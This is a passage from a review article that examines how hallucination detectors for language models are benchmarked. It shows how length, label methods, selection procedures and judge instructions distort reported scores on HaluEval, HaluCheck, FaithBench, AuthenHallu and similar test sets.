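|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |

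Two other classifiers fell to about 0.5. The simple linear probe had beaten both more elaborate methods on RAGTruth, but its score fell just as much on new data. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did work on text from other models, so activation-based detection can transfer in some conditions. Changing the model that writes the text is probably a milder test than changing the dataset, because a new dataset changes the questions, the prompt format and the proportion of errors at once.

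The question alone can reveal the label. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a model that guesses is right half the time on two-choice questions but almost never on open ones. HaluEval and HotpotQA contain both types, so a detector can gain accuracy by recognising the type of question, without detecting whether the model knew the answer.

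### Labels based on shared words

Seo and colleagues also describe incomplete answer keys. For one question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, the key lists only "physics", so the equally correct "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. Friel and Sanyal found a related problem with NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. GPT-4 marked 12% of the official answers as hallucinated but only 8% of ChatGPT's, and many of the questions had no answer in the supplied text.

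The method of comparing an answer with the key can cause larger errors. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a measure of shared words that researchers originally designed for summaries. It is

F = 2L / (a + r),

where a and r are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A common practice is to label an answer as hallucinated if F is below 0.3.

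Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how this practice affects detector scores. In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replied in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. F is 2/13, or 0.15, so the correct answer is labelled "hallucinated". In another example, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". F is 2/4, or 0.5, so the wrong answer passes.

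If the reference is a single word, every answer of six or more words falls below the threshold, even if it is accurate. The labels therefore partly reflect length, so any detector that responds to length will seem to detect falsehood.

Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer was correct given the reference. Mistral often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, its accuracy was 7.8% with the ROUGE-L labels and 39.0% with the GPT-4o mini labels. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on those answers, including a baseline that uses only answer length.

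| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore (how much hidden states vary between repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Answer length scored higher than every real detector under ROUGE-L labels. All the scores fell under the better labels, and semantic entropy's fell least. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divide the difference by the new score. Dividing by the old score gives a drop of 31%.

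These were among the largest drops. But for Llama, the average AUROC over the three datasets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy and from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity. ROUGE-L labels therefore inflate the scores of some detectors on some models, especially models that give long answers to short questions.

*The Illusion of Progress* also tests this effect directly. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding or removing facts. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

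Length remained a fairly good predictor even under the GPT-4o mini labels. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of several answers to the same question reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did better than length in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and did worse in one, so the claim that length can match or beat it holds only in some cases.

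Length has a different meaning here than in HaluEval because one model wrote both the right and the wrong answers, and its longer answers really were wrong more often. A detector can legitimately use length, but it should beat a simple word count before anyone concludes that it detects more than length.

The GPT-4o mini labels have problems too. They count refusals as hallucinations, although "I don't know" makes no false claim. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt included example answers. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, and they agreed with GPT-4o mini much more often. This shows that GPT-4o mini is the better method, but it doesn't show how often either method is wrong overall, because the sample left out answers on which the two agreed.

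### Labels that treat extra detail as an error

A judge model that recognizes paraphrases can still apply the wrong standard. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this using 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 questions. One annotator labelled every answer for factual accuracy, using outside sources where the reference was not enough. By these labels, 401 answers contained a false claim and 499 did not.

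Seven judge models received two main instructions. The first required strict faithfulness to the reference answer, while the second required only factuality and so allowed true information missing from the reference answer.

Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 76%. Under the second, it wrongly flagged 76 (15%), but its misses rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 84 correct answers under the first instruction and 54 under the second, so it seems to have interpreted the first one more loosely than GPT-5.4 did. Using a more capable judge therefore doesn't guarantee the intended labels.

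The second instruction was also longer and more structured, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each standard. They measured its agreement with the annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Changing the standard raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 with the short versions and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the factuality instruction raised kappa by only 0.025.

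Even with the better instruction, disagreement rose with answer length. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of answers cut off by the length limit. A long answer contains more claims, and one false detail makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

Some of this increase may come from the questions and the human labels. Of the 258 answers that broke off, 192 were replies to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A second annotator also agreed least with the first on this set. But the judges evidently had more trouble with these long answers than a person did. The second annotator's kappa fell only from 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on those that broke off, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.79 to 0.56.

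Automatic labels are therefore least reliable for the long responses that chatbots often give. If a detector's output and the labelling errors both depend on response length, its measured score can rise or fall even when the detector is no better or worse at finding false claims.

### Which results on induced errors hold up

A high score on HaluEval is not evidence that a classifier trained on it detects falsehood. A score of 95% on its questions is only slightly better than that of the length rule, and a score of 98% on its summaries is lower than that of a classifier that was not given the articles. To provide such evidence, a trained detector would have to score much higher with the context than without it, and keep that advantage on data from another source.

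HaluEval's low scores for prompted judges are more trustworthy. ChatGPT accepted most of the false answers to questions, even though it could easily have identified them by length and style. It may have accepted longer answers more often because they contained more detail. If so, it would miss a smaller share of false answers that were as short as the true ones, but its misses in the experiment would still be errors.

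Comparisons that keep the texts the same and change only the judge's information are also fairly reliable. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT facts from Wikipedia, the answers it judged stayed the same length, so its improvement is much more likely to have come from the facts than from a shortcut it had not been using before.

The ranking of the three tasks is less reliable, because the tasks differ greatly in how much irrelevant information gives away the answer. A classifier without context could sort 99% of the summaries into true and false, but only 67% of the dialogue replies. By this measure, dialogue has the least irrelevant information of the three, but its scores mostly reflect how well a judge catches swapped names.

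## Automated detectors compared across the three tasks

In the original HaluEval experiment, ChatGPT had the article when judging summaries but not the background passage when judging answers, so its scores are not directly comparable across tasks. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, gave their detectors source text in all three tasks. They drew 3,000 HaluEval texts per task, set each detector's threshold on 1,000 and tested the detector on the other 2,000. About half of the texts were false.

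### Cheap detectors under one protocol

All the detectors run on an ordinary laptop. Three measure how closely a text resembles its source. ROUGE-L counts shared words, semantic similarity compares overall meaning, and BERTScore matches individual words by their meaning in context. The fourth is an entailment model. Faujdar and Kadvani also combined the entailment score with semantic similarity in a weighted average, choosing the weights separately for each task. The table gives each method's AUROC.

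| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Combination | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The sampling error is about ±0.02, so the combination's lead is real in the first two tasks, but its lead of 0.007 over the entailment model on summaries could be due to chance.

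Other measures can make the poor results on summaries look better. BERTScore had the highest F1 of the five on summaries, 0.658, because it flagged 99% of the false ones. But it also flagged nearly all the true ones, and a detector that flagged every summary would get about the same F1.

### Why false texts overlapped more with the source

In question answering and dialogue, the false texts resembled their sources more than the true ones did, and the three resemblance measures work only because Faujdar and Kadvani treat high resemblance as a sign of falsehood. Their explanation is that ChatGPT wrote the false texts to be plausible, so it kept to the topic and reused the source's vocabulary.

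Length probably matters just as much in question answering, where the false answers are much longer than the true ones. Suppose the source has 60 words. On ROUGE-L, a true answer of two words, both in the source in the same order, scores 2 × 2/(2 + 60), or 0.06. A false answer of ten words, seven of them in the source in the same order, scores 2 × 7/(10 + 60), or 0.20. The false answer scores about three times as high, although a smaller share of its words comes from the source.

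The AUROC of 0.873 overstates how well the combination detects falsehood, because semantic similarity makes up 60% of its score in question answering. Its accuracy on that task was 80.3%, below the 92.5% that a simple length rule can reach.

Length does not help the entailment model in the same way. In question answering, the true answers it wrongly flagged were typically very short, such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II", and gave it too little text to confirm. Its AUROC still falls from questions to dialogue to summaries, so the tasks rank in the same order even without the resemblance measures.

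### Reading the whole document

The near-chance results on summaries could mean that small models can't do the task, or that they were given too little of the article. The entailment model received only the first 800 characters, while the median article has 3,458. It therefore could not confirm a true statement drawn from the remaining text, about three quarters of a typical article.

Faujdar and Kadvani varied this limit while keeping the model and summaries the same. The AUROC rose from 0.507 with 400 characters to 0.567 with 800 and 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200. The longest inputs exceeded the 512 tokens the model is configured for.

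They then removed the limit by cutting the article into chunks of 800 characters and the summary into sentences. The model compared every sentence with every chunk. If P(j, i) is the probability that chunk j implies sentence i, and the summary has n sentences, the score is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(j, i).

The model compares each sentence of the summary with each chunk of the article, so a summary of three sentences and an article of five chunks require 15 comparisons. Each sentence's support is the highest value it gets from any chunk, and the score is 1 minus the average support. If the three sentences have support of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the score is 0.4.

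This raised the AUROC from 0.567 to 0.683. A stricter version, which uses only the least supported sentence, reached 0.633. It may have done worse because a true sentence that combines facts from two chunks gets little support from either, and one such sentence is enough to make an accurate summary look false.

The researchers did not calculate confidence intervals for these gains, but an increase of 0.116 is more than four times the uncertainty in the starting score, about 0.025. The method needs about twenty times as many comparisons, so at the measured speed, checking 2,000 summaries would take around three hours instead of nine minutes.

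With the 800-character limit, the entailment model's AUROC was 0.146 higher on dialogue than on summaries. With chunks, the gap fell to 0.030, so most of the original gap came from how the model received the article. The gap between questions and summaries shrank by about half, from 0.228 to 0.112. The task itself accounts for at most the remaining gap, because the researchers did not tune the chunk method and a better one might reduce the gap further.

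### The order of the tasks depends on the detector

Other researchers have run each of their detectors on all three HaluEval tasks. *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports results for two newer open models, Phi-14B and Qwen3-32B, with two worked examples in the prompt. Luo and colleagues tested older models and HalluJudge, a 7-billion-parameter detector they had trained on their own dialogue data. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

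| Detector | Tested by | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Faujdar and Kadvani | 80.3% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Phi-14B | *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection* | 81.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection* | 71.7% | 83.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | Luo and colleagues | 68.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| vicuna-13B | Luo and colleagues | 65.3% | 72.2% | 53.0% |
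| HalluJudge | Luo and colleagues | 71.3% | 82.6% | 59.5% |

All six detectors did worst on summaries. Three did best on questions and three on dialogue. HalluJudge's training on dialogue could explain its result, but not the difference between Phi-14B and Qwen3-32B, which used the same protocol.

Which task is easiest also depends on the information the detector is given. When ChatGPT was given facts from Wikipedia, its best task changed from dialogue to question answering.

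### Strong judge models on graded errors

The largest recent test of judge models is HaluCheck, described in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It was built from about 42,000 pairs of true and false texts in English and Chinese. Its main part consists of Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. Three large open models rewrote the texts to introduce errors, and the researchers kept a false version only if all three models rated its quality highly. The judge receives no source, so the test measures factuality.

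The errors are obvious, moderate or subtle. An obvious one changes an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 to a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. A moderate one changes an Indian actress in Hindi television to a Bangladeshi actress in Marathi television. In a subtle example, the passage dates a 1941 song to 1942, gives it 28 weeks in the charts instead of 29, and cites a magazine article that does not exist.

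Another part of HaluCheck contains records of *agents*, language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search engines and databases. A detector must decide whether each step is faithful to the user's request, the tool's instructions and the results so far. In one record, a database returns an author's ID as 5, but the agent reports it as 8.

Qiu and colleagues tested fourteen models on each of these two parts, using balanced samples of 1,000 items per language. A judge could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The table shows the accuracy of eight of the models.

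| Judge model | Factual text, English | Factual text, Chinese | Agent records, English | Agent records, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 77.6% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 59.5% | 70.6% | 45.6% |
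| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 63.1% | 70.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 66.6% | 54.9% |

On factual text, most models other than the two Geminis scored between 50% and 70%, and a few slightly more. Because of the half points, a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%, so these scores mix knowledge with willingness to commit. If a is the accuracy and u is the share of uncertain answers, the share of definite verdicts that were right is

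(a − u/2) / (1 − u).

GPT-5 Mini was uncertain about 55.6% of the English texts, and 84% of its definite verdicts were right. GPT-5.4 was uncertain about 15.8%, and 75% of its definite verdicts were right. GPT-5 Mini has a lower score than GPT-5.4 in the table, but its definite verdicts were more reliable, though it may have answered only the easier items. Gemini 3.1 Pro was uncertain about 16.6% of the texts, and 92% of its definite verdicts were right.

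Most judges were much worse at finding the error than at noticing that a text contained one. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro got an F1 score of 73% for the passages it marked, and GPT-5.4 got 43%. When the models found an error, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected it 86% of the time and GPT-5.4 64%.

The grading of the errors did not work as intended. Averaged over the models, judges caught 87.5% of the texts with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle ones. This may be because the procedure added invented details to some texts with subtle errors, as with the magazine citation, which gave the judge more errors to detect. The number of altered names and figures also varied at random within each grade.

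Qiu and colleagues also wrote 500 descriptions per language of people, places and customs that do not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" to 93.2% of the English ones and called the rest false, so it accepted none as true. Qwen3-8B called almost all of them false, but this may reflect a tendency to call texts false more than any knowledge of what exists. This part of the test contains no true texts, and the same model was barely above chance on real subjects.

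#### Agent records

Qiu and colleagues conclude that agent records are harder than text. The best scores fit this conclusion, falling from 85% on text to 72% on agent records in English and from 84% to 65% in Chinese. In Chinese, 13 of the 14 models did worse on agent records. In English, however, most models did better on them, including GPT-5.4 and all the Qwen3 models in the table. The weaker models may benefit because agent records include the evidence, so the models don't have to recall it.

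The Chinese agent scores are so low partly because of false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same as a judge that flagged every record would. Some labels are also doubtful. When people checked samples of the planted errors, they accepted about 98% of those in text, 92% of those in English agent records and only 84% of those in Chinese ones.

Judges caught 84% of agents' misread results, 82% of their wrong tool calls and 73% of their faulty plans. A misread result contradicts a line elsewhere in the record, but a faulty plan may not contradict anything explicitly stated. Even when judges correctly flagged a record, they often failed to identify the step where the error began. On average, they found it in 56% of the records with obvious errors and 45% of those with subtle ones.

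#### Search, reasoning and extra training

Five Qwen3 models did better on factual text when they could reason before answering, and web search generally helped them more than reasoning did. The weaker models gained the most from search but could still do worse than strong models without it, because they did not always pick out the relevant evidence.

Training two Qwen3 models on examples from HaluCheck also improved their scores on HaluCheck's test items. On other test sets, the training raised scores for Chinese text but lowered them for English text and agent records. Like classifiers trained on HaluEval, the models evidently learned some things that were specific to their training set.

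### A small trained detector against large judges

A small model can match a much larger judge when the source is available and the claim is short. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its verdict. They first trained it on a larger model's explanations, discarding any that came with a wrong verdict or didn't help the small model reach the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained small model to the correct answer.

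FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 across 12 datasets covering summaries, answers to questions and other claims. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and the small model that FaithLens was trained from averaged 56.3. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. Running 1,200 items cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

The results differ widely between datasets. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens's slightly higher average comes mainly from two sets of summaries, one of BBC articles (79.0 against 72.7) and one of meetings (87.2 against 79.8).

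FaithLens averages 84.1 on the four summary datasets and 85.9 on the two datasets of long answers to questions. GPT-5.2 averages 81.5 and 86.3. These results do not clearly show that summaries are the hardest material in these tests, because FaithLens's scores vary more among the summary datasets, from 79.0 to 87.2, than its averages differ between the two tasks.

Which kind of summary was hardest to judge also depended on the model. GPT-4o did worst on summaries of CNN articles, scoring 62.3, compared with 74.9 on summaries of BBC articles. GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on the CNN set and did worst on the BBC set. A model's score on a particular collection is therefore hard to predict from a task label such as "summarisation".

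### Judging one reply or choosing between two

In 2024, Luo and colleagues used dialogue replies to repeat the side-by-side test in which ChatGPT had performed at chance on HaluEval's questions and summaries. They had GPT-4 write the false replies, and they also gave the judges the passage the conversation drew on.

When judges saw one reply at a time, two thirds of the replies were false, so a judge that flagged every reply as false would have been 67% accurate. Average recall allows a fairer comparison because it gives false and true replies equal weight, which makes chance 50%. Chance is also 50% when the judge chooses between two replies.

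| Judge model | One reply (average recall) | Two replies (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Seeing both replies helped GPT-4 and slightly hurt GPT-3.5-turbo, but both did worse than the bell-curve model of signal detection predicts. In that model, a judge that compares its suspicion of the two texts is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The single-reply results imply a d′ of 2.46 for GPT-4 and 1.59 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which would give accuracies of 96% and 87%.

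One reason for the shortfall is that models are biased towards one position in the pair. When Luo and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, GPT-4 was right 90.6% of the time with the false reply first and 85.9% with it second. For vicuna-7B, an older open model, the figures were 97.6% and 4.6%. It labelled the first reply false almost every time, so its average of 51% reflects position bias rather than the content of the replies. Because many small models have a strong position bias, a side-by-side test can understate how well they detect false text when given a single text.

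### Language and type of error

HaluCheck's English and Chinese parts come from different sources, so a gap between them may not be due to language. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead started from one set of English texts, made up of reference answers to questions and summaries of conversations. They translated these into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish and had native speakers check the translations. A language model then inserted one error into each text, and two annotators per language confirmed the errors and their types.

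The judges received the original text and the altered version and had to name the type of error: a wrong name, a wrong relation between correct names, or an invented statement. Because they had the correct text and did not have to decide whether the altered version contained an error, their scores do not measure how well they tell true text from false.

All 14 models did better on answers than on summaries, in every language. GPT-4o had the highest scores, with 88.6% on English answers and 80.2% on English summaries. In Hindi, it scored 81.2% on answers and 71.6% on summaries. Abdaljalil and colleagues note that GPT-4o also wrote the errors and may have detected its own patterns. English was the easiest language for every model and Hindi the hardest, with Arabic and Turkish in between.

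The type of error mattered more than the task or the language. On English answers, GPT-4o identified 96.1% of wrong names, 86.7% of wrong relations and 74.4% of invented statements. On summaries, the figures were 90.1%, 79.0% and 67.6%. HaluEval's uneven mixture of errors could therefore explain part of the difference between its tasks.

### What could explain the differences between tasks

The best-tested cause is the length of the source. Faujdar and Kadvani varied only how much of the article their entailment model received, and its AUROC on summaries changed by more than a tenth. But that was a small model with a short input limit. Large judge models can process a whole news article, and Qwen3-32B still did worst on summaries, so any effect of length on these models would have to come from failing to use a passage that was in the input.

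A second possible explanation is the share of the text that is wrong. One changed word makes up a quarter of a four-word answer but less than 2% of a 60-word summary. A detector that scores the text as a whole could easily miss such a small difference. The chunk method may have helped partly by judging each sentence separately, but Faujdar and Kadvani also changed how the article was handled, so their experiment can't isolate this effect.

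Si and colleagues came closer to testing dilution. They used GPT-4.1 to split each claim into single facts and counted the claim as supported only if the document supported every fact. FaithLens's score rose from 86.4 to 86.6, and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Dilution therefore seems to matter little for good detectors when claims are short, but the result could differ for whole summaries. Qiu and colleagues had their models alter 10%, 25% or 60% of the names and figures in a Wikipedia passage, which would allow a direct test, but they break down their results by degree of error instead.

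Outside knowledge clearly matters in question answering, the task in which Wikipedia facts helped ChatGPT most. The gains from web search in HaluCheck also suggest this. Missing knowledge can explain why questions rank below dialogue in some experiments and above it in others, but it can't explain poor results on summaries, since the article contains the evidence. It also can't explain why GPT-4o did eight points worse on English summaries than on answers in the experiment by Abdaljalil and colleagues. Their judges saw the correct text beside the altered one, so they needed neither outside facts nor a long source. The form of the text and the kinds of change made to it are therefore likely causes, at least when the task is to name the type of error.

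Context spread over several turns is the least tested explanation. An error in a late reply may contradict something from much earlier, or depend on what "it" refers to. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in 808 Korean conversations about finance, half of which contain a planted error. It also covers wrong numbers, misused financial terms and answers to questions that the supplied documents couldn't settle. Llama-3.3-70B was 72.2% accurate and Qwen3-8B was 72.0% accurate, but they made opposite mistakes. Llama flagged about 42% of the sound replies, while Qwen missed 47% of the false ones.

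These overall scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the earlier turns, because the set mixes contradictions between turns with errors a judge could find by reading one reply and its documents. The agent records in HaluCheck have the same limitation, because they are both long and spread over many steps. A direct test would place the same contradiction at different distances from the statement it contradicts, in conversations of the same total length.

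## Detecting errors that models make unprompted

Most of the detector scores so far come from tests on false text that a model was asked to write. Test sets of natural hallucinations, the errors that models make unprompted, avoid the giveaways that such requests leave in the text. But they are harder to label, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

### Conversations with chatbots

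Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test set called AuthenHallu from 400 conversations between real users and chatbots. They drew these from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed toxic ones and those with very short or very long questions. They then grouped the questions by topic, dropped groups that mainly asked for stories or code, and took the conversations nearest the centre of each remaining group, which made typical questions more likely to be included than unusual ones. The test set has 800 question-and-reply pairs, with replies from 25 chatbots.

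Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.591), and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200.

The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 pairs (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations. The rate reached 60% for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times. Of the 251 errors, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request and 9 were inconsistent with the conversation or the reply itself.

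A reply can have a "conflict with the request" error even if every statement in it is true. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the chatbot described the drug instead. The reply counts as hallucinated because it does not answer the question. Without errors of this type, the hallucination rate would be 21%.

Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to judge each pair without worked examples or a source to check against. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall that Ren and colleagues reported.

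| Judge model | Hallucinated replies caught | Sound replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5% | 17% | 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 28% | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 19% | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 19% | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 16% | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 8% | 38.5 |

A judge that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 47.8, and four of the six models scored either lower than that or only slightly higher. Qwen3-32B was right on 77% of the pairs, compared with 69% for a judge that accepted everything.

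People also disagreed about these replies, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. When Ren and colleagues scored the annotators against each other, the average F1 was 73.8, about 10 points above the best judge. The experiment included no commercial models, which might have come closer to the human score.

Combining judges by majority vote did not help. The best combination had an F1 of 62.7, slightly below Qwen3-32B alone, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing a judge the first exchange when it judged the second lowered the F1 of five models and raised Qwen3-32B's by only 0.4. Very few of the errors were inconsistencies with earlier text, so seeing the first exchange could help with few of them.

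In an earlier test set, DiaHalu (Chen and colleagues, 2024), language models talk to each other and people label the results. Nobody asks the models for false statements, so the errors are natural, but the questions don't come from users. Belikova and Rykov list its error types as non-factual statements, incoherence, irrelevance, overreliance and faulty reasoning. This is an even broader definition than AuthenHallu's, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. According to Ren and colleagues, the DiaHalu study found that models recognise conflicts with the conversation less well than conflicts with facts. When Ren and colleagues asked six models to name the type of error, four showed the same pattern and the other two, both Qwen models, showed the opposite.

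Judges do better when they can read the evidence. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A language model played the user and asked follow-up questions, and the chatbot had to cite sources. Outside the coding questions, the detector splits each reply into claims, searches the web and reads the cited source in full, so it can catch an invented detail attached to a real citation. For example, one chatbot cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

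Fan and colleagues compared the detector with two annotators on claims from ten replies about research papers. The detector agreed with the annotators' consensus on whether the source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older detector that reads only the snippets on a search results page agreed with the consensus 81.8% of the time. The test included little more than 100 claims, so each claim changes these rates by almost a percentage point, and it is not certain that the newer detector is better than the older one.

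### Summaries chosen because detectors disagreed

The best-known poor results on natural errors come from FaithBench (Bao et al., 2025). Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1, each summarised the same 75 articles. Annotators labelled unsupported or contradictory details "unwanted", details missing from the article but supported by general knowledge "benign", and unclear cases "questionable". In the original study, the best detectors' accuracy was near 50%.

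The choice of articles explains much of this. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the researchers ran several detectors on existing summaries and picked the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most.

Suppose two detectors are each right on 80% of all summaries and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of the summaries and both are wrong on 4%, so they disagree on the remaining 32%. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy on those summaries is 50%, however accurate they are on a random sample.

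The effect in FaithBench should be milder, because the researchers selected whole articles and kept all ten summaries of each. If half of the test items were disagreements and the other half a random sample, the two detectors would average

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%.

Selecting for disagreement also leaves out errors that every detector misses, which may be the most harmful ones in practice.

Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on FaithBench and three other sets of natural summary errors. AggreFact contains summaries by older models, TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGTruth contains summaries by models from 2023. The table gives balanced accuracy (another name for average recall), on which guessing scores 50%. The three general language models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and o3-mini) received the same prompt.

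| Detector | Used to select FaithBench | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | yes | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| TrueTeacher | yes | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck-7B | no | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |
| o3-mini | no | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

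Every detector did worse on FaithBench than its average on the other three sets. Scores fell by 12 to 20 points for the three detectors that helped select the articles, and by 17 to 24 for the other three. Choosing articles on which detectors disagreed guarantees errors only among the detectors used to choose them, so the articles must also be hard for detectors in general. Similarly, filtered false answers to medical questions that fooled one model tended to fool others.

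The highest score in these tests was 68.8%, for o3-mini with a different prompt, well above the original "near 50%". Part of the difference comes from how the studies labeled benign and questionable cases. Tamber and colleagues left them out, while the original study counted benign details as acceptable and questionable ones as errors. When Tamber and colleagues counted both as errors, o3-mini's score with that prompt fell to 65.2%.

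For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had nine models summarise texts from nine sources, including news, medical papers and interviews. They kept only texts for which a language model found an error in at least one summary, and annotators confirmed a real error for 93.3% of them. Choosing texts this way gives researchers more errors to study, but it favours texts with errors that a language model can already detect.

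### Showing the judge labelled examples

The company Vectara ranks more than 130 language models by how often its detector, HHEM, flags hallucinations in their summaries, so any bias in the detector can change the ranking. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, proposed a replacement called FaithJudge. It gives a judge model other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, before the model assesses a new summary.

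With nine such summaries, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The model still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models ordered 6 of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing ranking.

FaithJudge works for a leaderboard because each new model summarises the same articles. Someone checking a summary of a new document has no labelled summaries of that document to show the judge, so o3-mini's score without examples is the better guide to ordinary use.

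### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many chatbots look up documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) is an early collection of errors that models make when using this method. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B wrote the responses for its three tasks. Annotators marked whether each error contradicted the source or added something the source didn't support, and whether it was evident or subtle.

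The models are old, but newer detectors still make mistakes on their output. Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini on up to 150 sources per task, using only sources for which at least one model had made an error. The table gives balanced accuracy.

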